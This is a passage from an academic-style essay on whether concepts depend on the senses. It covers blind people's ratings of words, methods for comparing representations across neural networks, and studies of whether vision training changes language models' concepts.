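Speed and colleagues studied 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people of similar age and education. Each participant rated 100 Dutch nouns from 0 to 5 on how strongly people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. Blind participants gave touch an average rating of 3.35, compared with 2.74 from sighted participants. Their touch ratings were higher for every type of thing except animals, which included alligators, storks and others that people rarely get to touch. The average ratings for sight, 4.09 from blind participants and 4.36 from sighted participants, did not differ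 significantly.

That last result is limited because the question asked how *people* experience a thing. The researchers worded it this way because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 for sight every time. A blind person can know that people mostly experience butterflies by looking at them without having any visual knowledge of butterflies. Lacking sight did have small, scattered effects on the ratings. The two groups' ratings of individual words agreed less for sight (a correlation of 0.55) than for touch (0.93). Blind participants rated satin as more visual than sighted participants did, and perfume as much less visual, perhaps because they had never seen the bottles.

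### How language stands in for a sense

Blind people presumably learn the colours of things from other people, who mention some colours more readily than others. Speakers mention the colour of a banana because a green one isn't ripe, but they have little reason to mention the colour of a bear to someone they assume can see it. Ostarek and Bottini suggest that this is partly why blind people know more about the colours of fruit than of animals.

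People can also learn a fact from language without anyone stating it. Words for things that look or feel alike tend to appear in similar contexts. When researchers used such patterns to predict which of the senses a word relates to, they succeeded only roughly, and the main pattern they found mixed sight with touch. Kim and colleagues think people learn more through inference. A listener who learns that a creature is a kind of bird can conclude that it probably has feathers, even if nobody has said so. Researchers still disagree about how much each route contributes.

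What people learn in this way ends up in a different part of the brain from what they learn by sight. In one imaging study that Ostarek and Bottini describe, people judged how similar colours were from their names. Brain activity reflected these similarities in the visual cortex of sighted people, but in areas associated with language in blind people. This fits Clark's example of accountants who do the same sums with different equipment, since the two groups represent the same pattern of relations among colours in different brain areas. Some differences remain, because a blind person has to ask someone else which of two jumpers is red.

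This evidence doesn't show that language can supply all of a mind's meanings. Reinboth and Farkaš (2022), in *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts*, distinguish a direct route to meaning, through perception, action and emotion, from an indirect one through language and other people, and argue that all concepts ultimately rest on the direct route. Someone blind from birth has used the direct route for thousands of words, including "warm", "smooth" and "bigger than", so they already know a lot about satin when they hear that it is shiny. Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, has no such starting point, and neither does a language model trained only on text.

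### Why correlations do not settle the matter

When people read "kick", brain areas that control leg movements become active. Many researchers took this as evidence that readers understand the word by re-enacting a kick. But the activity might instead be a result of understanding the word, just as reading "lemon" can make someone's mouth water even though saliva isn't part of the word's meaning. Scans showing that the activity and understanding occur together are consistent with both explanations.

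Reaction times often have the same weakness. People who have just read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread. They may have pictured the bird, or they may have worked out that a bird in the sky has its wings open, which could have helped them without any mental picture. Ostarek and Bottini complain that researchers have too often been content with results that fit their own theory but also fit its rivals.

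Re-enacting perception and movement may be necessary for understanding, useful without being necessary, or neither. The evidence from the people born without arms rules out the view that someone must be able to re-enact an arm movement to understand it, but not the broader view that some re-enactment is necessary, because they may picture the movement instead. Blind people's knowledge of colour is better evidence against the broader view, since no other sense supplies colours. A few blind people might still connect colours with something else, like the man described by the philosopher John Locke who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

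Evidence from brain injuries is rarely conclusive either, because injuries seldom damage only one ability. Many studies have reported that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, also have trouble with words for actions. But a preregistered study with more closely matched words found no such trouble.

Experimenters can test whether re-enactment is useful by disrupting it in healthy people and seeing what gets worse. In one experiment, meaningless visual patterns made people worse at answering whether a table is round but not whether it is furniture. In another, with 205 participants, remembering shapes or doing a similar visual task interfered with judging whether a word named something alive, especially when people knew the thing mainly by sight. These results suggest that sighted people use their visual system to think about how things look. Together with the studies of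 blind people, they suggest that the senses contribute to thought but that something else could do the same job.

### What does not carry over to AI systems

Human bodies are very similar. A person born without arms still has legs, eyes and skin, and has spent a lifetime watching other people use their hands. But a laptop and a robot arm may have no sensor or effector in common. The small differences between blind and sighted people's concepts therefore put no upper limit on how different two machines' concepts could be.

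People also adapt without anyone arranging it. In people blind from birth, brain areas that usually serve vision respond to language, and touch plays a larger part in how they think about things. A robot that loses its camera won't adapt like this unless its program is still learning and has something else to learn from. A bodily change that people would adjust to within months could therefore leave a robot with fixed settings permanently worse off.

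The link between "good" and the dominant hand also depends on people liking what they find easy. A robot with one stiff arm and one smooth one would record that the stiff arm fails more often. It would have no reason to prefer zebras on the smooth arm's side unless its designers had made ease count in favour of things unrelated to the task.

Machines are better subjects than people in one respect. An engineer can copy a trained robot's memory exactly, give one copy a new hand, leave the other unchanged, and then compare what the two memories contain. Vannuscorps and Caramazza had to compare eight people without arms with 27 others who differed from them in many other ways. Schone and colleagues had scans from before and after, but could not know how the same three people's brains would have changed if they had kept the arm.

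## Measuring whether networks share concepts

Two neural networks trained separately cannot be compared unit by unit, the way an engineer could compare two copies of a robot's memory entry by entry. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, one for each of its units, and its training starts from random settings. The unit that responds most strongly to handles in one network may occupy the same position as one that responds to shadows in the other, and the two networks may not even have the same number of units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, faced the same difficulty in neuroscience, where comparing a computer model with a brain seemed to require knowing which unit of the model matched which recorded cell.

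### Distances and neighbours

Researchers can get around this problem by comparing relations between items instead of comparing individual units. They show both networks the same items and treat each network's activations for an item as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. They then measure the distance between every pair of points within each network and compare the two sets of distances. This works for networks of different sizes because each distance is a single number, however many dimensions the space has.

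Suppose two networks have learned to recognise objects, and the experimenter shows them a cup, a mug, a hammer and an axe:

| Pair | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|
| cup–mug | 3 | 4 |
| hammer–axe | 4 | 3 |
| cup–hammer | 5 | 6 |
| mug–axe | 5 | 6 |
| cup–axe | 6 | 5 |
| mug–hammer | 6 | 5 |

One way to compare the columns is to correlate them:

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

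Here a and b are the distances in the two networks, and ā and b̄ are their averages (both 4.83). The result is 3.83/6.83 = 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Another way is to ignore the distances and compare only which items are neighbours. In both networks, the mug and the cup are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the axe and the hammer, so the overlap is 1. But the second-nearest neighbours all differ. If we count two neighbours for each item, the overlap drops to 0.5, below the 0.67 expected by chance. So these networks can come out as identical, moderately similar or less similar than chance, depending on the measure.

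Four items are also far too few. The names of the objects in network B can be shuffled in 24 ways, counting the correct one. Eight of these give both a correlation of at least 0.56 and perfect agreement on nearest neighbours, so a third of the possible pairings do as well as the correct one.

Two of the shuffles give a correlation of exactly 1. In one, B's hammer is matched with A's cup, its axe with A's mug, its mug with A's hammer and its cup with A's axe. The two networks have arranged their four points in exactly the same shape, and differ only in which object is where. According to *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023), Paul Churchland thought that one could compare two networks without a common reference point, because there would generally be only one way to match their shapes. Here there are two perfect matches, and both pair cups with tools. We know that A's cup corresponds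 to B's cup because the experimenter showed both networks the same cup. So the measure gives holists the degrees of similarity they appealed to, but using it requires knowing what each point is a response to.

### Colours through different sensors

Churchland's confidence came from a method that Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, devised to answer Fodor and Lepore. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were measurements of how much light each sample reflected at various wavelengths, and the networks received them in four different encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the sensory systems of different species:

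- "Real" gave 12 of the readings as numbers between 0 and 1.
- "Binary" wrote the same 12 readings as 96 zeros and ones.
- "Gaussian" turned each reading into a bump of activity across five units.
- "Sequential" gave only the three digits of the sample's position in a list.

They trained five networks on each encoding, measured the distances between samples in each network's hidden layer (the layer between input and output), and correlated those distances between networks. Networks with the same encoding but different random starts correlated above 0.87. Excluding the sequential encoding, networks with different encodings still correlated above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 if they shared an encoding. The hidden-layer distances correlated only weakly with the distances between inputs (0.23 for the real encoding), so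 the networks had reorganised their inputs.

This is evidence against the view that systems with different sensors must learn different concepts, but the sensors differed less than their description suggests. The real, binary and gaussian encodings contained the same 12 readings. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the encodings to be quite dissimilar, but the distances among the real inputs correlated almost perfectly with those among the gaussian inputs, and at about 0.6 with those among the binary inputs. Switching encodings is more like changing the file format of a camera's pictures than replacing the camera with a touch sensor.

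The sequential encoding is a better stand-in for a new sensor because its inputs were almost unrelated to those of the other encodings. Networks that used it matched the other networks less well, and in the second experiment the correlation with the real encoding was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right, but they didn't test it. Even this encoding carried some information about the colours, because the list was sorted by colour.

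All the networks also learned the same task, so some of their agreement comes from the five labels they learned to produce. If two networks each put all samples of the same color at a single point, with a separate point for each color and the five points equally far apart, their distances would correlate perfectly, whatever sensors they had. Each network used one encoding throughout, whereas the robot's gripper was changed after training.

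Networks trained on the same task can still arrange what they learn differently. Townsend reran the colour experiments with similar results, and found that networks trained on various colour tasks arranged colours in ways that matched human judgements of which colours are alike. But networks trained to recognise individual faces arranged the people differently from one network to the next. This is probably because similarities between colours are already present in the reflected light, while a network that only has to tell ten people apart can put any of them next to any other.

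### Pictures and captions

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It states that as networks become more capable, they converge on one shared representation of the world, even if they were trained on different tasks or learned from different kinds of data, such as text, images, sound or touch. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is only the shadow of an ideal form. If the hypothesis is right, a body affects a system's concepts mostly at the start, and less as the system learns more.

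*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main test, in which Huh's team gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. For each picture they found the ten nearest pictures, and for its caption the ten nearest captions. The score was the share of items that appeared in both lists, counting a picture and its caption as the same item. The better a language model was at its own task, the higher it scored with the vision models.

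The scores were low, so the case for convergence depended on their upward trend. When Koepke and colleagues ran this test on the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, they got 0.135, which means that on average between one and two of the ten neighbours were the same. Chance would give about 0.01. The result is clear evidence that a model trained only on images and one trained only on text share some structure, but the score is far below what a shared representation would give.

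### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. One reason is width. On measures that use all the distances or similarities at once, two unrelated sets of random numbers get a positive score, which rises with the ratio of units to items. The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. That score tends to rise with the number of pairs, and two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs while two 32-layer networks have 1,024.

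Their correction is the shuffling from the cup-and-hammer example, done on a larger scale. They mix up which caption belongs to which picture, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. They then find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is the real score and 1 the highest possible one, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

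or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. (These figures are invented.) The calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.118, so the large model's apparent advantage has gone.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and checked how closely each measure tracked the language models' ability before and after calibration. The correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a common measure that compares all the pairwise similarities in two networks at once. It fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours. The chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on the number of neighbours and items, so a larger model's size does not inflate its score.

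They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours, but networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on every distance, as the cup and the hammer show. The models did not agree on distances even among neighbours.

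In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) pointed out a weakness in this correction. When an analysis reports the best pair of layers, the threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance scores, and these scores can rise faster than the real score as models grow. Calibration may then remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a strong rise in CKA with model size (0.68) into a strong fall (−0.85), while in the Pythia family the rise barely changed (0.93 before and 0.89 after). When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

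I don't think this rescues the Platonic hypothesis. The LLaMA-1 data covered only three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically reliable. The trends also depended on how the researchers rescaled the networks' activity before comparing it. In the BLOOMZ family, with the layer fixed halfway through the network, the trend in CKA was 0.70 with one rescaling method and −1.00 with another. The trend in neighbour overlap, the measure that had held up after calibration, went from 0.84 to −0.92. Shi and colleagues say that global convergence remains an open question, which is fair given these figures.

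### Broad categories and fine distinctions

In a collection of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only two cars, each will be the other's nearest neighbour in both a vision model and a language model, however differently the models represent cars. With more cars, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the test with up to 15 million items. With ten neighbours, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 at 1,024 items to 0.008 at 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

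Agreement between two vision models or two language models didn't fall in this way, and their overlaps were still between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The picture–text overlap also held steady when Koepke and colleagues always counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours. In a collection of a million, that means 10,000 neighbours. Overlap among that many can show that both models group cars with cars, but not that they agree on which cars are alike.

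Shi and colleagues reply that part of the fall comes from the larger collection setting a stricter test, since the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer to an item than the ten nearest out of 1,024. In their own measurements, on sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures, the overlap between a vision model and a language model typically fell by about a third each time the set doubled. Between two vision models it fell by about 14%, and between copies of one language model trained from different random starts it fell by less than 1%. The overlap expected by chance halves with each doubling. The stricter test therefore reduces overlap much more between models with different senses than between models with the same one, as Koepke and colleagues had claimed.

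Short captions might explain the gap, since a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having an AI model write descriptions of up to 500 words for each picture. Longer descriptions improved the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances, agreement then levelled off at 51% to 58% of that between two good vision models. Among the newer language models they tested, those with higher scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer matched vision models any better.

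Koepke and colleagues compare the result to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick's Umwelt consists of warmth and a bat's of echoes, and the two may overlap only partly. The result gives some support to the weak form of Wang's claim. Learning through a different sense seems to leave broad categories much the same but change the finer distinctions within them. Blind and sighted people's beliefs about the sizes of animals showed a similar pattern. A robot that learned from touch instead of sight would probably still distinguish handles from hinges, but differ in which handles it treats as most alike.

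### Which items are related, and how far apart

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate these differences, the paper used the minimum spanning tree, a global measure that ignores distances. The tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. The paper built one tree for each network and counted the links the two trees shared.

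Each of the same 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and more capable models generally shared more. You et al. concluded that networks converge globally as well as locally on which items are related.

The four objects show why this conclusion may be too quick. In both networks, the tree links cup to mug and hammer to axe. The third link, which joins the crockery to the tools, is either cup–hammer or mug–axe in network A, and either cup–axe or mug–hammer in network B. The trees therefore share two of their three links, but both of these join nearest neighbours, and the only link that reflects the wider arrangement is different. Shi and colleagues proved that such a tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they examined, these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared. The remaining shared links exceeded chance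 in nearly all pairs, so there is some global agreement, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that larger models shared more of these links.

You and colleagues also tested how much of the agreement survives if the lengths of the shared links have to match. Each shared link counted for

w = exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two networks after adjustment for overall scale, and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets the tolerance. A smaller τ is stricter. The second column below follows from the formula, and the others give their results:

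| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour agreement that remains | Tree agreement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The large drop in the last row comes at a setting where a link counts for almost nothing unless its two lengths match to within a percent or two. You et al. acknowledge that a stricter rule is bound to lower the scores. They put more weight on a second finding, that the tendency of more capable models to agree more also faded as the rule became stricter.

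Shi and colleagues argue that all four groups were applying tests of different strength to much the same models, and that a pair of networks can pass one test and fail a stronger one. Researchers can describe mathematically exactly what two networks have in common, but they still have to decide how much the networks must have in common to share a concept. A holist has the same problem with degrees of similarity. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tried to choose between measures by checking which ones group vision models by their design and training. Measures that compare distances did this well, while measures that allow any linear conversion from one network to the other did worse. This is a good reason to use distances for telling types of network apart, but it doesn't show that distances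 capture meaning, because representations in two networks of different types might still have the same meaning.

### Same shape, different use

All of these measures capture how a network responds to items, but not what it does with the response. Suppose an experimenter applies them to the robot on the day it receives its suction pad. The camera and the network are unchanged, so every picture produces the same activity as before. The correlation is 1 and every item has the same neighbours, even though pulling on handles no longer works. No comparison of this kind can detect a new effector until the network has learned from using it. An informational atomist will consider this result correct, but for Wang the measures leave out half of what matters.

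Comparing distances between hidden-layer activities can also show a difference between networks that use a concept in the same way. If we double the activity of one hidden unit and halve the strength of every connection leading out of it, the network produces the same outputs for every input, but the distances in its hidden layer change. Shi and colleagues show that training can produce such differences by itself. They trained pairs of very simple networks on the same kind of data, with the same task and different random starts. Under plain training, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size passed their tests for matching neighbours or matching distances. With weight decay, a standard adjustment that keeps the connections small, the pairs agreed reliably once they had enough data. So if a network with a new sensor has a different geometry, an experimenter needs to know how much two networks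 with the *same* sensor would have differed.

*Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003) seems to give the right account of Laakso and Cottrell's result. If two networks respond to the same samples, give the same outputs and have the same internal arrangement, nothing else could make their contents differ. So passing the test is enough for sameness of content, but only when the networks also share samples and outputs. Passing isn't necessary, because two networks could form the same groups of samples but place the groups differently, which the philosopher Calvo Garzón had raised as an objection to the test. For Shea, the arrangement shows which groups a network has formed, and the content of a group depends on what its samples have in common that helps explain the network's outputs.

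A vision model and a language model don't meet these conditions, because one takes in pixels and the other words, and they produce different outputs. Even if their geometries matched perfectly, they might not represent the same things. A match across millions of items would be hard to explain as a coincidence, so it would still be strong evidence of a common source. But that source could be the statistics of what people photograph and write about, and the two models might use those statistics in quite different ways. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues make a related criticism of comparisons between brains and neural networks, arguing that researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from similar geometry about how the two systems work.

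Model stitching, which Koepke and colleagues mention among earlier methods, tests more directly whether one network can use what another has learned. An experimenter joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, usually with a small trained connection between them, and checks whether the combination still performs the task. In early experiments on image recognition, the first layers of different networks were more interchangeable than the later ones. With the robot, an experimenter could join the part that processes pictures, trained with the gripper, to a controller trained with the suction pad. If the pad then finds the flat front of the drawer, the part trained with the gripper contains the information about drawers that the suction pad's controller needs, whatever the distances between representations are.

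## Giving a language model sight

Joining parts of two trained networks can show whether one can use what the other has learned. Building a vision-language model, which learns from images as well as text, comes closer to giving a trained network a new sensor. Developers usually start with a trained language model. A second network, already trained on pictures, turns each picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The developers then train the combined system to answer questions about pictures, which usually changes the language model too.

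Researchers can then compare the same language model before and after it learned from pictures. They can give both versions the same written questions, with no pictures, and see whether sight has changed how the model handles words. Connecting the picture network does not change the model's answers to text before training begins, just as NARS keeps the same concept of Garfield until its camera supplies a picture.

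### What text leaves out

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four language models rate about 4,442 English words and compared their ratings with those of thousands of people. Some questions, such as how exciting a word is, didn't mention the senses or the body. Others did, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

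The researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for features unrelated to the senses or movement, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 produced all six of those results for the senses and movement. In a comparison of how the words were arranged relative to one another, the two GPT models did worse on movement than on the senses, while Google's two models did about equally badly on both.

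At first the models often replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. Like the blind people who rated how visual words are, a model that answers well may be drawing only on knowledge of other people's experience.

GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were trained on images, unlike their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The newer models agreed more closely with people, especially about features that correlate with vision in human ratings, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How closely a feature was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

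We would expect this pattern if sight had helped, but the companies also changed much else between one model and the next, and published few details. Xu, Peng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, performed comparably to GPT-4, so general improvements might explain much of GPT-4's lead. The four main models date from 2023 and are now several generations old.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared properly matched pairs of models and found a much smaller benefit. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Across four pairs, the version with vision training scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average. As one would expect, the gain was slightly larger on visual questions,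 at about 2.7 points compared with 1.4 on the rest. But even the best of the four vision-trained models got only 54% of the visual questions right, compared with 85% for people. Many of these questions required imagining how a shape would look when folded or turned, which a model may not learn from pictures with captions.

Training a language model on pictures can also make it worse at language. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reviews attempts to add pictures to the training of small models that learn from limited text. Most of these models didn't beat the baseline models, and some lost language ability because captions are poor examples of language.

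### Knowing a thing and using it

In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision training changes what a model knows about categories or how well it uses that knowledge. Someone who knows that whales are mammals may still say there are no mammals in a bay where whales are swimming, because they were thinking of seals. They have the knowledge but fail to use it.

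Researchers compared seven matched pairs of models, each made up of a language model and a vision-trained model. They gave each model a written description of a scene, such as a dog on a surfboard, and asked questions such as whether the scene contained any mammals. To get credit, the model also had to answer correctly when the researchers replaced "mammals" with each of four categories that didn't include dogs. In six of the seven pairs, the vision-trained model did better, although neither model was shown a picture during the test. The exception was LLaVA-1.5, which did no better than Vicuna, the language model it was built on.

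The researchers then tested the knowledge directly, with questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" This time, the two models in most pairs performed about equally well. The researchers also compared how the models in each pair arranged words internally, using a measure designed to reflect which categories fall under which. The correlations were between 0.95 and 0.99, and neither model was clearly closer to a standard dictionary of categories.

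The difference appeared when a model had to apply a category to a particular scene. The researchers examined one pair of models, built on Qwen2.5, in more detail. They measured how much more similar each model's internal state for "dog" in the description was to its state for "mammals" in the question than to its states for the wrong categories. This measure generally predicted correct answers better in the vision-trained model than in the other model. The vision-trained model's states also differed more clearly between questions with a right category and questions with a wrong one.

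Qin and colleagues conclude that vision training left the model's knowledge much as it was but improved how the model used it. Their results fit this well, though they acknowledge they haven't shown that the internal differences cause the better answers. It's less clear that sight was responsible. Vision training includes a lot of practice at answering questions about scenes, and practising on written descriptions might help a model in the same way. To rule this out, someone would have to train a third copy of the language model on similar questions, with written descriptions instead of pictures. The third copy would also show how far the internal arrangement drifts under any further training, and so whether 0.95 is low.

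The researchers also looked for a more specific effect of sight. The vision-trained Qwen model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines, with an estimated effect of 0.52 (standard error 0.19). The estimate for the text-only model was 0.23 (standard error 0.17), which was not statistically significant. But the two estimates differ by only 0.29, and if they were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 0.25. This is weak evidence that visual similarity affects the vision-trained model more.

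*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) offers some further evidence that a language model changes little inside when it is trained to process images. The paper breaks a model's internal activity down into features, which are recurring patterns that researchers can often interpret. When a vision-trained model processed words, its features stayed close to those of the original language model, but they shifted more when it processed pictures. However, the method started from the original model's features and adjusted them, which makes a close match more likely.

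A strict holist will still say every concept has changed, since none of the correlations is exactly 1. In Wang's terms, vision training seems to have affected the "current meaning" of words in a particular task more than their "general meaning".

### When pictures change how a model reads

Tests of category membership may not reveal the effects of sight, because a model can learn that cats are animals without knowing what either looks like. *A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) used a task in which sight should help a great deal. Models were given short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order, and were asked how many of each shape a program would draw. The models did much better when they saw the finished drawing. But with only the program, the vision-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral did no better than the originals,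 and their internal states contained no more information about the shapes.

The researchers then trained a vision model to produce, from the program alone, the internal states it would have had if it had seen the drawing. They didn't give it the question or the answers during this training, but it got better at counting shapes from text, even in drawings more complex than those it had trained on. So after ordinary vision training, the model could see shapes but didn't use that ability when it read about them. Whether a new sensor changes how a system handles its old inputs depends on what the training rewards.

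In a more artificial experiment, training on images did improve performance on text. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes a small model trained on written lists of up to eight objects, which scored only 37.2% on longer lists. After further training with images in place of the written lists, it did much better on longer written lists. Longer inputs explained only part of the improvement. A picture can enter a model as 196 separate pieces, and adding meaningless pieces to the text training also helped.

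Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, took the opposite approach. They removed something related to vision from a model's internal states and checked which written tasks suffered. They averaged the model's states for text and for pictures, and took the direction from one average to the other, scaled to length 1, as *v*. While the model was reading text, they replaced each state *h* at selected layers with

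h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where α sets how much to remove. With α = 1, a state (3, 4) and a direction (1, 0) would give (0, 4), so the model loses whatever lay along that direction and keeps the rest.

In the model Chameleon-7B, this reduced accuracy at following written directions by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. The model therefore relied on something connected with vision to reason about space, even though its input was only text.

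It is harder to show that vision training created this reliance. The researchers think it did in Chameleon, because removing the same direction from the text-only model LLaMA-7B lowered its score by only 2 points. But Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch on text and images together, so it isn't a later version of LLaMA-7B. Directions in separately trained networks need not correspond, so the direction removed from LLaMA-7B may have had no particular meaning there.

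The Qwen models allow a better comparison, because Qwen2.5-VL was built from the text-only Qwen2.5. Removing the vision model's direction from the text-only version reduced accuracy on spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than on logical ones, so the model was already relying on that direction without any training on images. In a newer Qwen pair, the extra damage to spatial tasks was about 34 points before vision training and 30 after it. Before vision training, the removal also lowered accuracy by about 5 points on every task, while afterwards it left the logical ones unaffected. Vision training seems to have made the direction more specialised without making it more important.

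These results are compatible with the failure at counting shapes. Zhang and colleagues showed that a model needs a certain internal direction to reason about space, but not that vision training improved its reasoning. A model could use the same mechanisms for pictures and written directions and still be no better at written directions than it was before vision training.

### Human-like structure, unlike answers

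If text-only models already have internal states suited to spatial reasoning, they may have learned much of the structure of human concepts without sight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found that they had learned it. They gave descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" to LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only on text, and had it supply the word. After 24 examples, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. They treated the model's internal state just before the word as its concept of the thing described.

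These states were organised much as people organise the same things. The researchers assigned each object to the category with the most similar average state, which matched people's categories 91% of the time. They also used the states to predict human ratings, such as how fast or how large animals are. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The model did less well at choosing the odd one out of three objects, agreeing with people 52% of the time. Chance would give 33%, and the best possible score was about 68%. The largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape. Colour is also where blind people's knowledge differs most clearly from sighted people's.

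Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They asked each model what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and sorted the answers into four groups: senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associations between words. They checked whether the models gave each kind of answer for the same nouns as people did. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. A second experiment with different nouns gave 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. The models gave more word associations and fewer answers about feelings than people did, and larger models did no better.

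This gap looks larger than it is because the human figures compare averages over groups of people, in which individual quirks cancel out. Asking one model ten times is more like asking one person ten times, and one person's answers would probably match the group average much less closely. But this doesn't explain why the models erred in the same direction, or why they resembled one another more than they resembled people.

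The same models did much better when the researchers asked them to rate how strongly 751 nouns related to colour, emotion, morality and 11 other dimensions. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.76, compared with an estimated human limit of 0.89, and larger models generally did better on this task. In two smaller models, the researchers also found internal features that tracked many of these dimensions.

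So the two studies conflict less than they seem to. One covered mostly physical objects and measured how a model's concepts relate to one another, while the other used abstract nouns and recorded models' answers when the prompt didn't specify what to consider. A model can have learned that grief is more emotional than geometry and still answer "grief" with "loss" and "mourning", where a person might mention a tight chest. As with the categories in the matched pairs, a model may not use the knowledge it has. The three models named above can all process images, so sight has evidently not closed this gap.

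### Closer to people without a new sensor

Wang expected a camera to bring a system's concept of Garfield closer to a human one. Whether it does so is a separate question from whether it changes the concept. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) shows that similarity to people can be low in a model that processes images, and can rise without a new sensor. GPT-4o-mini can process images, but its ratings of how visual things are initially had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. The researchers then trained it on human ratings of how strongly people experience various things through each sense and through movement, which gave it no experience of the things themselves. On words with human ratings for comparison, the overall similarity between the model's arrangement and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

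Some of what the model learned carried over to ratings it had not been trained on. A version trained only on Dutch ratings for the senses also improved on English ratings for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. But the model's ratings improved much less when the training material was presented as questions and answers. This suggests that part of the gain came from learning how to give ratings rather than from a general change in the model's concepts.

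A new sensor can also make a system's concepts less like people's. If a robot learned from an ultrasonic rangefinder to group handles by their echoes, it would have information about handles that people lack, but it would score worse in a comparison with human ratings. To find out whether its concept had changed, an experimenter should instead compare how the robot classifies and reasons about handles before and after it gets the sensor. Few of the matched-pair studies have found such differences in language models after vision training.

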